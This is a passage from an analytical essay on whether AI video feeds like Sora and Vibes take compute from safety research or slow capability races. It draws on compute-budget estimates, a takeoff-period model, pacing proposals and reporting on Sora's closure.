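But Meta had this income long before it launched Vibes. It can run the feed at a loss for years without cutting its research, so it can't have launched Vibes because it needed research money. Vibes might eventually earn something. Meta is the company most likely to make money from an AI video feed, although it needs the money least, and Mowshowitz expected it to be better than OpenAI at selling ads in one. Vibes might also keep users from moving to a rival's app, which would protect Meta's existing advertising income.

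### Which research the money buys

If a product does make money, its developer can spend that money on capability research as easily as on safety research, and Altman's reply gives no reason to expect it to go to safety. When OpenAI closed Sora, he said the company needed to concentrate its computing power on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing. Automated researchers could build stronger models as well as work on alignment.

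If revenue from a popular chatbot paid for an extra $1.1 billion of research, and the developer divided it in Gan's ten-to-one ratio, $1 billion would go to making models more powerful and $100 million to making them safer. The safety budget would grow in dollars but not as a share of research spending. Nobody has measured whether the extra safety research would lower the risk by more than the other $1 billion would raise it.

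One answer from defenders is that some safety research requires access to frontier models, so a developer that can't afford to train them would have to study weaker ones or rely on a competitor. This is a serious point, since methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. But it only justifies spending enough to stay near the frontier, not pushing the frontier forward.

Another answer is that if a careful company runs short of money, less careful ones will take the lead. This is a reason to fund a company only if it really is more careful than its rivals, and every frontier developer can claim to be.

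A company with secure income might also be freer to delay a risky release. In late 2026, OpenAI was in the opposite position, with flat revenue, missed targets and a stock market listing planned for 2027. A more profitable product would have eased the financial pressure, but it might equally have raised the targets, because investors tend to expect a growing business to keep growing.

A developer could give safety research a fixed share of its revenue or compute, so that every successful product automatically funded more of it. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2023, when it pledged computing power to its safety team, but it did not keep the pledge.

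## The view that engagement products mainly slow the race to stronger models

If a developer would otherwise have used a feed's chips to build stronger models, the feed slows that work down. Someone who thinks stronger models are dangerous could then welcome the feed, however worthless the videos are. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer has a limited number of chips and engineers.
2. Without the feed, it would use most of the feed's share for capability research.
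3. The feed therefore delays more powerful models.
4. The delay lowers risk, because people have longer to prepare for each new level of capability.

Critics who say that feeds take resources from safety research agree that engagement products divert compute, staff and attention from other work, but they expect more of those resources would otherwise go to reducing risk. Altman's stated reason for closing Sora, which Boing Boing quotes, supports the delay argument on this point. He wanted the compute for automated researchers, which could speed up capability work more than almost any other project, so the delay argument implies that the closure was a bad outcome.

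### How long the delay might be

Taking chips away from capability research slows it less than proportionally. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. Under this assumption, a developer that halves its research compute keeps about 71% of its pace, presumably because it drops the least promising experiments first.

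Gan applies this to a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It lasts 18 months at full speed, when half of all compute goes to capability research. If *x* is the share that goes to capability research, Gan's assumptions imply that the period lasts

*T* = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(*x* / 0.5)) months.

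In the earlier example, a feed runs on 4,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips. If the developer closed the feed and moved those chips to capability research, *x* would rise to 0.54 and the period would shrink to about 17.6 months. The feed therefore causes a delay of about 13 days. If the developer would instead have spread the chips across its other uses in proportion to their current shares, the delay is about a week.

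These figures depend on Gan's square-root assumption and on the feed keeping its 4% of the chips for the full 18 months. But they suggest that a feed of this size would do little to slow the race to stronger models, even if the rest of the argument is right.

### Few people defend the view outright

Most support for the delay argument comes in passing remarks. Shakeel Hashim came close to making it in October 2025, in Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*. He thought Sora and a new checkout feature in ChatGPT suggested that OpenAI was distracted, while Anthropic had just released what seemed to be the world's best coding model. He expected Anthropic's focus to serve it better in the race to AGI, but wasn't sure this was good, since people might come to wish that "it, too, got distracted by an AI video feed". This was a wry closing line rather than a defense of the feeds, which he also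 called a bit bleak.

In *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, Mowshowitz did not credit the feeds with slowing anyone down, though he seems a likely supporter of this view because he believes that building AGI any time soon would be highly unwise. He did find it odd to build a feed "in this (AI researcher) economy", which suggests he saw that it would take up researchers' time.

The forum thread *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas* opens with the question of why OpenAI would spend staff, compute and management focus on products like Sora and its web browser, Atlas, instead of racing toward more powerful AI. Several commenters doubted that OpenAI was still racing single-mindedly. One wanted to believe that progress was stalling, but thought OpenAI was more likely trying to become an "everything app". Another thought progress had stalled, which the advances of 2026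 have since refuted. If a company launched a feed because its research had run out of ideas, the feed would not be the cause of the slowdown.

The argument may have few defenders because it would equally justify leaving chips idle. Switching off 4,000 chips would delay stronger models as much as using them to run a feed, without exposing anyone to the feed. People who want slower progress can also ask for more direct measures.

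### A minimum share for customers

The closest policy proposal comes from a group that forecasts AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The group lists four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
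- minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research
- a ban on using the newest models for AI research, for example those less than nine months old
- a limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

The minimum shares are the part of the proposal that resembles the delay argument. In the group's example, a developer must use at least 70% of its compute to run models for external customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The customer minimum slows capability research because chips that serve customers can't be used for training or experiments. A 100% minimum would amount to a pause, since the developer would have to leave idle any chips its customers didn't need. The AI Futures Project thinks the customer minimum would be enough to control the pace of frontier development without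 a safety minimum, but recommends both for balance. The rule costs developers less than switching chips off because they can keep earning money from their existing models.

Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of how much stronger this brake is than a feed.

| Situation | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Feed closed, all its chips moved to capability research | 54% | 17.6 months |
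| Full speed, with the feed running | 50% | 18 months |
| 70% customer minimum, safety research stays at 5% | 25% | 22 months |
| Both minimums, with some safety work also advancing capability | 10% in effect | 28 months |
| Both minimums, with no such spillover | 5% | 33 months |

The fourth row assumes, as the AI Futures Project does, that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The group doubts that a regulator could reliably distinguish safety research from capability research, so it would make developers publish the code and results of research done with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would then bear the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

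Entertainment would apparently count toward the customer minimum, because the proposal doesn't restrict what external customers use the model for. A clip that a user generates in a video app would therefore count toward the 70%, although the proposal doesn't discuss users who pay nothing. Training the video model would not count. A developer with too few paying customers might start a feed to meet the minimum, since generating free videos can use a lot of chips. That would slow capability research as intended, but would disappoint anyone who hoped the chips would do something useful. The AI Futures Project mentions a broad category, "beneficial compute", as another possible target for regulation, and a government could define it to exclude feeds.

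The proposal would also change how a feed operates. Developers would agree not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers. They would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, since a company could otherwise have a customer generate training data and send it back. Read literally, the ban on training with customer data would stop a developer from using likes and views to improve its video model, and perhaps from training the feed's recommendation system on them.

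The biggest difference between a feed and a legal minimum is that a company can close its own feed whenever it likes. It has most reason to do so when research becomes more valuable, which is when slowing the race would matter most. A legal minimum, with auditors inside the company, would still apply then.

### Growth can pay for more chips

One objection is that a successful feed attracts money, which the developer spends on compute. In the example, the developer needs only 8% more chips in total to cancel the longest delay the feed could cause, provided it divides them in the usual proportions. Any chips beyond that speed up capability research. A large social network would also give the developer political influence, which it could use to oppose rules that would slow it far more than the feed does.

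Sora's earnings were much too small to pay for 8% more chips at OpenAI, and Meta could already afford its research before it launched Vibes. The objection is therefore weak for the two feeds that exist, unless Sora's early popularity did more to persuade investors than its later decline suggests. It is stronger for consumer products in general. ChatGPT uses many chips that could otherwise be used for research, but it has probably sped OpenAI up by bringing in revenue and investment.

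Defenders can also point out that new data centers take a year or two to build, so the delay comes before the extra chips. But this timing counts against their view if AI is more capable by the time the chips arrive, because the developer then goes slower while the danger is small and faster when it is large.

A feed that made a lot of money might also slow a company by changing its priorities. Hashim worried in Transformer that if Sora or online shopping began to earn more than OpenAI's core models, the company would find it hard not to put them first. He meant this as a criticism, but a supporter of the delay argument would welcome that shift if it made OpenAI less interested in AGI.

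### Video research may be part of the race

The delay argument also assumes that work on a video feed does little for more general AI. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* disputes this, arguing that an app full of likes, views and comments is an effective way to get feedback on a world simulator, much as ChatGPT provides feedback on text. A commenter in the forum thread similarly argued that Atlas, as a browser, can supply training data on AI agents carrying out tasks.

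The point about Atlas is more convincing, because a record of an agent booking a flight shows whether the agent succeeded, while a clip may be popular only because it is funny. OpenAI also continued its work on world simulation without the app.

The objection is still strong when applied to the research behind the Sora app. If language models lead to AGI, chips and researchers devoted to video are mostly diverted from that goal. If AGI depends on simulating the physical world, Sora's researchers were working on the main problem, and a feed that justified a larger video team would have sped up progress. Brockman's description of Sora as a different branch from the GPT models fits the first possibility better, but OpenAI also presented Sora 2 as a step toward training future systems. The chips that generated clips for users are the most likely to have only slowed progress, because developers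 learn little from running a finished model. Vibes, which launched with models from other companies, probably did even less for Meta's own research at first.

### Delay helps only if someone uses it

Gan argues that extra time reduces risk only if safety research produces better protection in that time. Gan separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down adds more months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, so a delay without any progress on safety makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

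A feed's effect on a developer's safety knowledge depends on how the developer would otherwise have used the chips. If all 4,000 would have gone to capability research, the feed takes nothing from safety research and gives it 13 more days. That gain is small, because in Gan's scenario even a developer using every chip for safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk. At that rate, 13 days would reduce the risk by about a tenth, and at the usual 5% of compute the reduction would be smaller.

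The delay argument probably fails by its own standard if the developer would otherwise have spread the feed's chips proportionally across its other work. Closing the feed would give safety research about 4% more chips and shorten the time before stronger models arrive by only about 1%. The developer would end that period with more safety knowledge unless returns diminish so steeply that doubling safety compute speeds up learning by less than a quarter.

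The best reply is that others besides developers need time. Governments can write rules, outside researchers can test models, and companies can improve their security against theft. The AI Futures Project counts such benefits in favor of pacing. But it also thinks time is worth most late in the takeoff period, when more capable AI can help with alignment and governance, while a constant cut in research compute gains most of its time early. A week or two gained from a feed in 2025 or 2026 is probably worth much less than the same time later.

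### Rivals may keep going

A developer that slows down may only lose its place to a competitor. At the level of countries, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, so China would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. On these estimates, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close.

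That reply works for a rule that applies to every American developer, but less well for a feed, which slows only the company that runs it. If OpenAI loses two weeks to a video app and Anthropic loses none, the next level of capability may arrive on the same day from a different company. The feed delays the frontier only if its owner is far enough ahead that no other company would have reached the next level first, or if rivals rely on copying the owner's work.

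A change in who leads could still affect risk. Someone who trusts Anthropic more than OpenAI might welcome OpenAI's distraction, and a company with a comfortable lead might spend more time on testing. But a close competitor could respond to OpenAI's distraction by pushing harder. Feeds could slow the frontier as a whole only if the other leading developers were distracted too, and Anthropic has never launched a video feed.

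## How much compute engagement products use

The example of the imaginary developer with 100,000 chips assumes that its feed uses 4% of them. The arguments about feeds would change greatly if the real share were 0.4% or 40%. No developer has published how much compute its feed uses, so anyone who wants to know the share has to estimate the feed's compute and divide it by an estimate of the company's total.

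### OpenAI's compute budget

The earliest detailed estimate is from Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, including $5 billion on R&D. It is based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only one year's portion. Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the full cost $2 billion, and added it to training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training.

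That assumption could easily be wrong, but it makes little difference to the split. R&D's share of the total is about 74% if OpenAI spread the cost over two years and about 77% if it used three. A bigger weakness is that the documents included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, so each half was about $8 billion. Products took a much larger share than in 2024 because spending on inference more than quadrupled, while spending on R&D rose by about 60%.

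Leaked accounts provide a check on these figures. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited documents that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. Of this, $10.6 billion counted as R&D and $6 billion as cost of revenue (the cost of delivering what a company sells). These payments are an inexact measure of compute because they may include Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales, and they exclude chips rented from other companies. But the total is close to $16 billion, and 62% of it went to R&D, so "roughly half" may be a little low for R&D's share.

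OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, a figure Brockman gave in testimony. That is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI does not estimate how much of the 2026 spending will go to research.

Epoch AI measures compute in chips as well as dollars, because a dollar buys more computing power over time. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses this capacity and the power that different chips draw to estimate that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, with a 90% range of about 1.25 million to 2.2 million. The estimate covers chips that OpenAI uses for R&D and inference, whoever owns them (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

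### Anthropic's compute budget

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on R&D. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion to train models, which Epoch AI used as the R&D figure. Epoch AI calculated inference spending from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin implies serving customers cost $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treated all of it as inference.

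Better figures became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. Gan calculates from the filing's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

These are upper bounds, probably because financial statements don't normally list the chips used for each sale. The nearest item is the cost of revenue, which can include payment fees and customer support as well as inference. If all of it were compute, paying customers would have used 38%, so they probably used less. Epoch AI's $2.7 billion for inference is likely to be slightly too high for the same reason.

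The bounds also apply only to paying customers. The remaining 62% in 2025, and 73% in early 2026, covers research, free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. A free video feed would be counted there too, so someone who read the 73% as a research budget could miss a large engagement product, although Anthropic doesn't have one.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | How it was divided | Basis |
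|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about 74% R&D | investor documents, partly a forecast |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about half R&D | media reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion | no public estimate | Brockman's testimony |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about 60% R&D; at most 38% paying customers | press reports; financial statements |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.6 billion in the second quarter | at most 27% paying customers | financial statements |

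The bound for Anthropic's customers fell while its sales were growing rapidly. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, and the company says in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Anthropic's accounts suggest that research grew, whereas in Amodei's toy example such demand squeezes it. One reason may be that Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which left room for both research and customer use to grow. Gan thinks Anthropic also turns away some inference it could sell, to keep chips in research. If so, executives limit how much compute even a very popular product takes from research.

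### Feeds that Meta and Google already had

Facebook and Instagram are by far the largest engagement products at any frontier developer. Even without generating any videos, they use a great deal of AI compute to choose posts and ads for billions of people. Epoch AI describes the recommendation systems behind Instagram's feed as large transformers, the type of neural network that language models also use.

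Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that Meta used roughly half its compute for frontier AI and half for recommendation systems in mid-2025. At the end of that year, Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, including some it may not have installed yet. If the split still held, recommendation systems were using the equivalent of around a million H100s, more than half as many as OpenAI had for everything.

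The split has probably changed since. Meta began to prioritize frontier AI in late 2025, promised its new superintelligence lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about a million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 606,000 to 1.64 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how Meta divides its chips between the lab and its feeds.

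Google is in a similar position, but less is known about how it divides its compute. It owned the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half is split between Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation systems, but the proportions are unknown.

Whether engagement products use a lot of compute therefore depends on whether "the developer" means the AI lab or the whole company. A feed like Vibes may use a small share of the compute in Meta's AI lab. Across Meta, feeds may use nearly as many chips as frontier AI, or more. But few of those million chips would go to safety research if Meta gave up on AI video, because they support Meta's advertising business and most would do so even without Vibes.

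Vibes adds the cost of generating clips to the cost of ranking them. There is no public estimate for either.

### What Sora cost to run

Estimates of Sora's running cost differ widely. In autumn 2025, Forbes estimated that the app could be costing OpenAI about $15 million a day, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that each ten-second clip might cost roughly $1.30. Kotaku quotes a Wall Street Journal report from around the time of the app's closure that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day", which the Journal attributed to a person familiar with the matter.

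Over a full year, $1 million a day is $365 million and $15 million a day is about $5.5 billion. Dividing by OpenAI's 2025 compute budget gives

$365 million / $16 billion ≈ 2.3%

and

$5.5 billion / $16 billion ≈ 34%.

The first share would make Sora a small project. With the second, a free app for funny videos would have been taking a third of the company's compute. Other ways of measuring the share change the numbers but leave the same fifteenfold gap:

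| | At $1 million a day | At $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute budget | 2.3% | 34% |
| Share of the half spent on inference | 4.6% | 68% |
| Share of the 2026 budget | 0.7% | 11% |
| H100s that the money would rent at $2 an hour | 21,000 | 310,000 |
| Those chips as a share of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 | 1.2% | 18% |

The shares of the 2025 budget somewhat overstate how much of OpenAI's compute Sora used, because they compare a full year of Sora with a year in which OpenAI had far fewer chips at the start than at the end. The app ran for only 93 days of 2025, so its actual share of that year's bill was about 0.6% on the lower estimate and 9% on the higher one. The last row of the table, which uses a typical market price for renting an H100, better reflects Sora's share while it was running.

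Most of the gap between the estimates seems to come from the number of clips. At $1.30 each, Forbes's estimate of $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips. But the Journal reported that Sora peaked at about a million daily users, who would have had to average eleven or twelve clips each per day. The app's free allowance was about five a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If a million people had used up that allowance, their clips would have cost about $6.5 million a day, less than half of Forbes's estimate.

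At the same price per clip, $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips. That is less than one per user at the peak and about one and a half per user after the audience had fallen to 500,000. That rate is much more believable for an app where many people mostly scroll, so Mathivanan's price could be about right even though the total was far too high.

The higher estimate is also hard to believe because it would leave too little for everything else. If Sora had used 68% of OpenAI's inference budget, about $2.5 billion a year would have remained to serve ChatGPT's roughly one billion users and all of the company's business customers, who were paying for a product that worked.

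The $1 million figure is better founded, since it fits the number of users and came from someone with apparent knowledge of the company, though that person is a single anonymous source. The figure is also a loss, not a running cost as The Decoder describes it. In-app purchases brought in less than $20,000 a day in the best month, too little to create much of a gap between the two. But most of Sora's revenue came from people who subscribed to OpenAI's paid plans, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If the Journal's source counted part of that subscription revenue as Sora's, the app cost more than $1 million a day to run. If the loss included salaries and moderation, compute was only part of that cost.

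The cost probably also changed over time. According to Futurism, Peebles posted on 30 October 2025 that OpenAI would have to reduce the number of free videos because it didn't have enough chips. Companies don't usually ration what they can easily afford, so Sora may have cost several million dollars a day in its first weeks.

Sora probably used between 1% and 5% of OpenAI's compute for most of the time it was open. The 4% in the example with 100,000 chips is toward the top of that range. If the feed used 2.3% instead, closing it and spreading its chips in proportion to the developer's other work would give safety research about 120 more chips, compared with 210 at 4%.

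OpenAI could afford such an app more easily now. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (October 2026) describes Sora as one of several "server-intensive" side projects that OpenAI had cut. If a revived Sora cost as much to run as the old one, it would take less than 1% of the company's 2026 budget.

### The cost of developing the video model

Running costs leave out the compute used to develop Sora's models. OpenAI has not published that figure, and the best available estimate is for an older version, Sora Turbo. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, a hundredfold range that includes the estimate for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main language models at the time.

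If H100s rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed, 10²⁴ operations cost a bit over $1 million and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. The upper figure is as much as the Sora app lost in four and a half months. If final runs made up a tenth of the R&D compute for video, as they did for OpenAI overall in 2024, all the R&D compute for video could have cost from $14 million to $1.4 billion.

So development may have used more compute than the app did. It is unclear how much of that compute should be attributed to the app, because OpenAI was building video models before it had a feed and also sold access to them. The clearest link is The Decoder's report that OpenAI canceled training runs for new video models when it gave up on Sora.

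### Why video costs more per user than text

By a rough comparison, Sora cost OpenAI far more per user than ChatGPT. At $1 million a day and between 500,000 and a million daily users, Sora cost one or two dollars per user per day. Half of OpenAI's 2025 compute budget, divided by ChatGPT's roughly one billion users, is two cents per user per day. That understates ChatGPT's cost per daily user, because many of the billion don't use it every day. But even if only a fifth of them did, a Sora user would have cost at least nine times as much as a daily ChatGPT user.

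*Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* ("Why did Sora lose to Codex?"), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, offers an explanation based on how video models of this kind work. The explanation is Leiphone's own reconstruction, not an account from OpenAI.

The model first compresses the video and cuts it into small blocks, or patches, each covering a little of the picture for a short time. The number of patches is roughly

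*N* ≈ *T* × *H* × *W*,

where *T*, *H* and *W* are the clip's length, height and width after compression. A clip that lasts twice as long and is twice as high and twice as wide has eight times as many patches. The cost can rise even faster than that, because a transformer normally compares every patch with every other one, and eight times as many patches make 64 times as many pairs.

The model then processes all of these patches many times. It starts from random noise and removes some of it in each pass, a method known as diffusion. Making *D* passes takes roughly *D* times as much compute as making one.

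A language model also runs many times, once for every word or part of a word it writes. But it can store most of its calculations about the earlier text and reuse them, so each new word needs little extra computation. A video model can't reuse much, because every pass changes the whole clip.

Text requests are also easier to combine. A chip can work on many conversations at once and start a new one as soon as another finishes. Clips of different lengths and shapes are harder to process together, so the company must either make users wait until similar requests arrive or run its chips less efficiently.

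Text products can also use a lot of compute. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may call its model dozens of times to fix one bug, and each call can include a long record of files and test results. But a coding agent often waits while a test runs, and the chips can serve someone else in the meantime. Altman said on a podcast in August 2026 that Sora was a good product and could have become a good business, but used too much compute. Leiphone attributed the problem less to the total amount of compute than to the difficulty of sharing it.

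### Whether chips that serve video can train models

The chips are mostly interchangeable, so the same Nvidia chips can generate a clip, answer a question or train a model. Gan reports from the registration statement that Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and divides it between customers, internal work and the development of new models.

Moving chips from one job to another still takes some effort. A large model has to stay loaded on its chips to respond quickly, so a company is likely to keep separate groups of chips for video and text, according to Leiphone, and resize them as demand changes. Training a large model also requires thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, while chips that serve users can be spread across many sites. Those scattered chips are still useful for smaller experiments, and experiments use most of a developer's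 R&D compute.

Long leases make the problem more serious. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a poor match could be very expensive.

On the lower estimate, Sora's chips would have been useful for research but not transformative. Its budget would have been enough to rent 21,000 H100s, between a fifth and a half of the cluster that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, a language model, in 2024. That training run lasted 3 to 5.5 months. On the higher estimate, OpenAI could have run at least three such clusters instead of the app, which is another reason to doubt that estimate.

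A developer can also rent spare chips to a competitor. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data center. Through deals like this, a company willing to pay can get more chips sooner than it could by building a data center. Closing a feed might therefore give another company more chips and add nothing to the owner's own research, on safety or anything else.

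### What the public accounts leave out

None of these accounts shows what share of a developer's compute goes to engagement products. OpenAI's accounts separate research from the cost of revenue, and Anthropic's make it possible to separate paying customers from everything else. Measuring the share for engagement products would require knowing how much compute each product used and deciding how much of the shared models' training to attribute to it.

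Some of that information may not exist even inside the companies. Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". OpenAI must have had an internal estimate for Sora, since the cost was a reason to close it, but the only public figure is the Journal's.

ChatGPT is even harder to classify. It now carries ads, but people use it for work and study as well as for company and entertainment. It also uses far more compute than Sora did. Engagement products might have taken a large part of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 if all of ChatGPT is counted as one, but would have taken a few percent at most if it is left out.

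The closest thing to a public account of a consumer AI company's compute spending comes from MiniMax, a Chinese developer that runs a companion app, Talkie, and a video generator, Hailuo. It had to publish detailed finances before listing its shares in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, it spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Even at MiniMax, serving users took only about a fifth of compute spending, although some of the R&D compute must have gone into developing the video models.

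## Where Sora's compute and staff went after OpenAI closed the app

Outsiders can rarely tell how a developer would have used a feed's chips and staff if it had never built the feed. Sora's closure is the best test so far because reporters found out where some of the app's resources went afterward.

### The end of the app

Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, Axios reported, but interest faded within three months. Downloads fell 32% from November to December 2025, a time of year when most apps do well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Daily users also fell by about half.

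The closure was still a surprise. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* notes that the Sora team was posting about new editing tools the week before, and that OpenAI presented extra safety tools only two days before announcing the closure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the Sora app |
| December 2025 | Disney agrees to license its characters and invest $1 billion |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces the closure |
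| 26 April 2026 | The app and website close |
| 24 September 2026 | Date set for the end of developer access |
| October 2026 | The Information reports talks on reviving Sora |
| November 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it has disbanded its robotics team |

According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company gave developers five months longer than the app's users to use Sora through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. OpenAI therefore can't have freed all of Sora's chips in the spring.

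### The lost Disney deal

Under the December agreement, Sora's users could make clips with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney also planned to become a major customer of OpenAI and buy $1 billion of its shares, but the investment still depended on final agreements and approvals, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Drops Sora Short-Form AI Video Platform* (2026). The closure ended the deal, and a source told Axios that no money changed hands.

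Accounts of how Disney found out differ. TechFinitive cites reports that OpenAI and Disney teams met on a Monday to discuss a joint project, and that the Disney team learned of the closure half an hour later. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman said he gave Disney's current and former chief executives advance notice. Both accounts could be true if the executives had not yet told their staff. Altman also said the companies were still looking for another way to work together.

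The Disney deal is the clearest example of Sora attracting capital, which defenders of consumer products count as one way an app can support research. Disney's $1 billion would have covered Sora's reported losses of $1 million a day for more than two and a half years. But Disney would have received shares in return, and OpenAI had no trouble selling shares to others, having recently announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Its willingness to lose Disney's money suggests that it needed chips more than cash.

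### OpenAI's reasons

In a brief public explanation, an OpenAI spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for compute. The company also told CNN (2026) that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.

In an interview on the podcast Mostly Human, quoted by TheWrap, Altman said that a few times in its history OpenAI had realized something important was about to work so well that it had to stop other projects. The first time was with GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI shut down its robotics work and several other projects that were going well. He thought the next generation of models and agents was another such moment, and said, "It's always about compute."

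Reporters largely confirmed this and gave more detail about what the compute was for. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI wanted chips for coding and business products based on Spud, the code name for its next family of models. Tangermann writes in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* that this mattered more than Sora's bills or its copyright problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* draws on the same Journal report, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that pressure from Anthropic was decisive and that people inside OpenAI feared the low-quality clips would damage its brand.

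The Information also reported complaints from employees that Sora was a drag on computing resources while OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google, according to a passage Parekh quotes in *OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics*. Staff's public criticism at Sora's launch had not been about resources. But the employees who complained about computing resources seem to have worried about falling behind competitors, not about neglecting safety.

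Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* adds a legal motive, since closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety problems before a possible share offering. On the same day, OpenAI also stopped trying to handle shoppers' purchases and shifted to helping them browse. That change probably freed few chips, so the company must also have wanted to free up staff and attention. Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, had told employees a week earlier to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users.

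Compute was probably still the main reason for the closure. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing resources to Spud before it announced the closure. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would not have needed to do that first.

OpenAI could also have dropped the feed and kept the video model. The Sora team proposed training a new model to generate videos inside ChatGPT, but the company decided this would cost too much and gave up video generation altogether. The closure is therefore a test of what a feed and its video model together take away from other work. Closing a feed that only showed existing videos would free far fewer chips.

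### What the chips did next

The chips that OpenAI moved before the announcement went to running Spud, whose initial development was complete by then. They had been generating clips for Sora's users and now served users of OpenAI's coding and business products. OpenAI can't have moved all of Sora's chips by then, because the app stayed open for another month.

This matches the case in the earlier example where the developer would otherwise have used the feed's chips to run its coding tool, so neither research budget gains anything. If all of Sora's chips went to paid products, then Sora had been displacing paid work and had taken no chips from safety research.

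Some of the freed compute probably also went into research on more capable language models. OpenAI canceled its training runs for new video models, so the closure freed R&D compute as well as the chips that had served users. According to The Decoder, the company redirected its compute toward coding, business and agent products, and improving those takes research as well as inference.

Altman also described the purpose differently from the Journal, emphasizing automated researchers. In Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, he describes a near future in which they could fit a decade of scientific discovery into a year. That sounds more like research than selling software to businesses, but the two descriptions are compatible because a model that writes code for customers can also write it for OpenAI's own researchers. Running such a model for an OpenAI engineer is inference,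 but it also speeds up capability research.

This reallocation is fairly good evidence that Sora's chips had another use that could speed up the race to stronger models, which supports the argument that feeds mainly slow that race. It doesn't show that Sora caused much delay, since the app probably used only a few percent of OpenAI's compute.

### Where the researchers went

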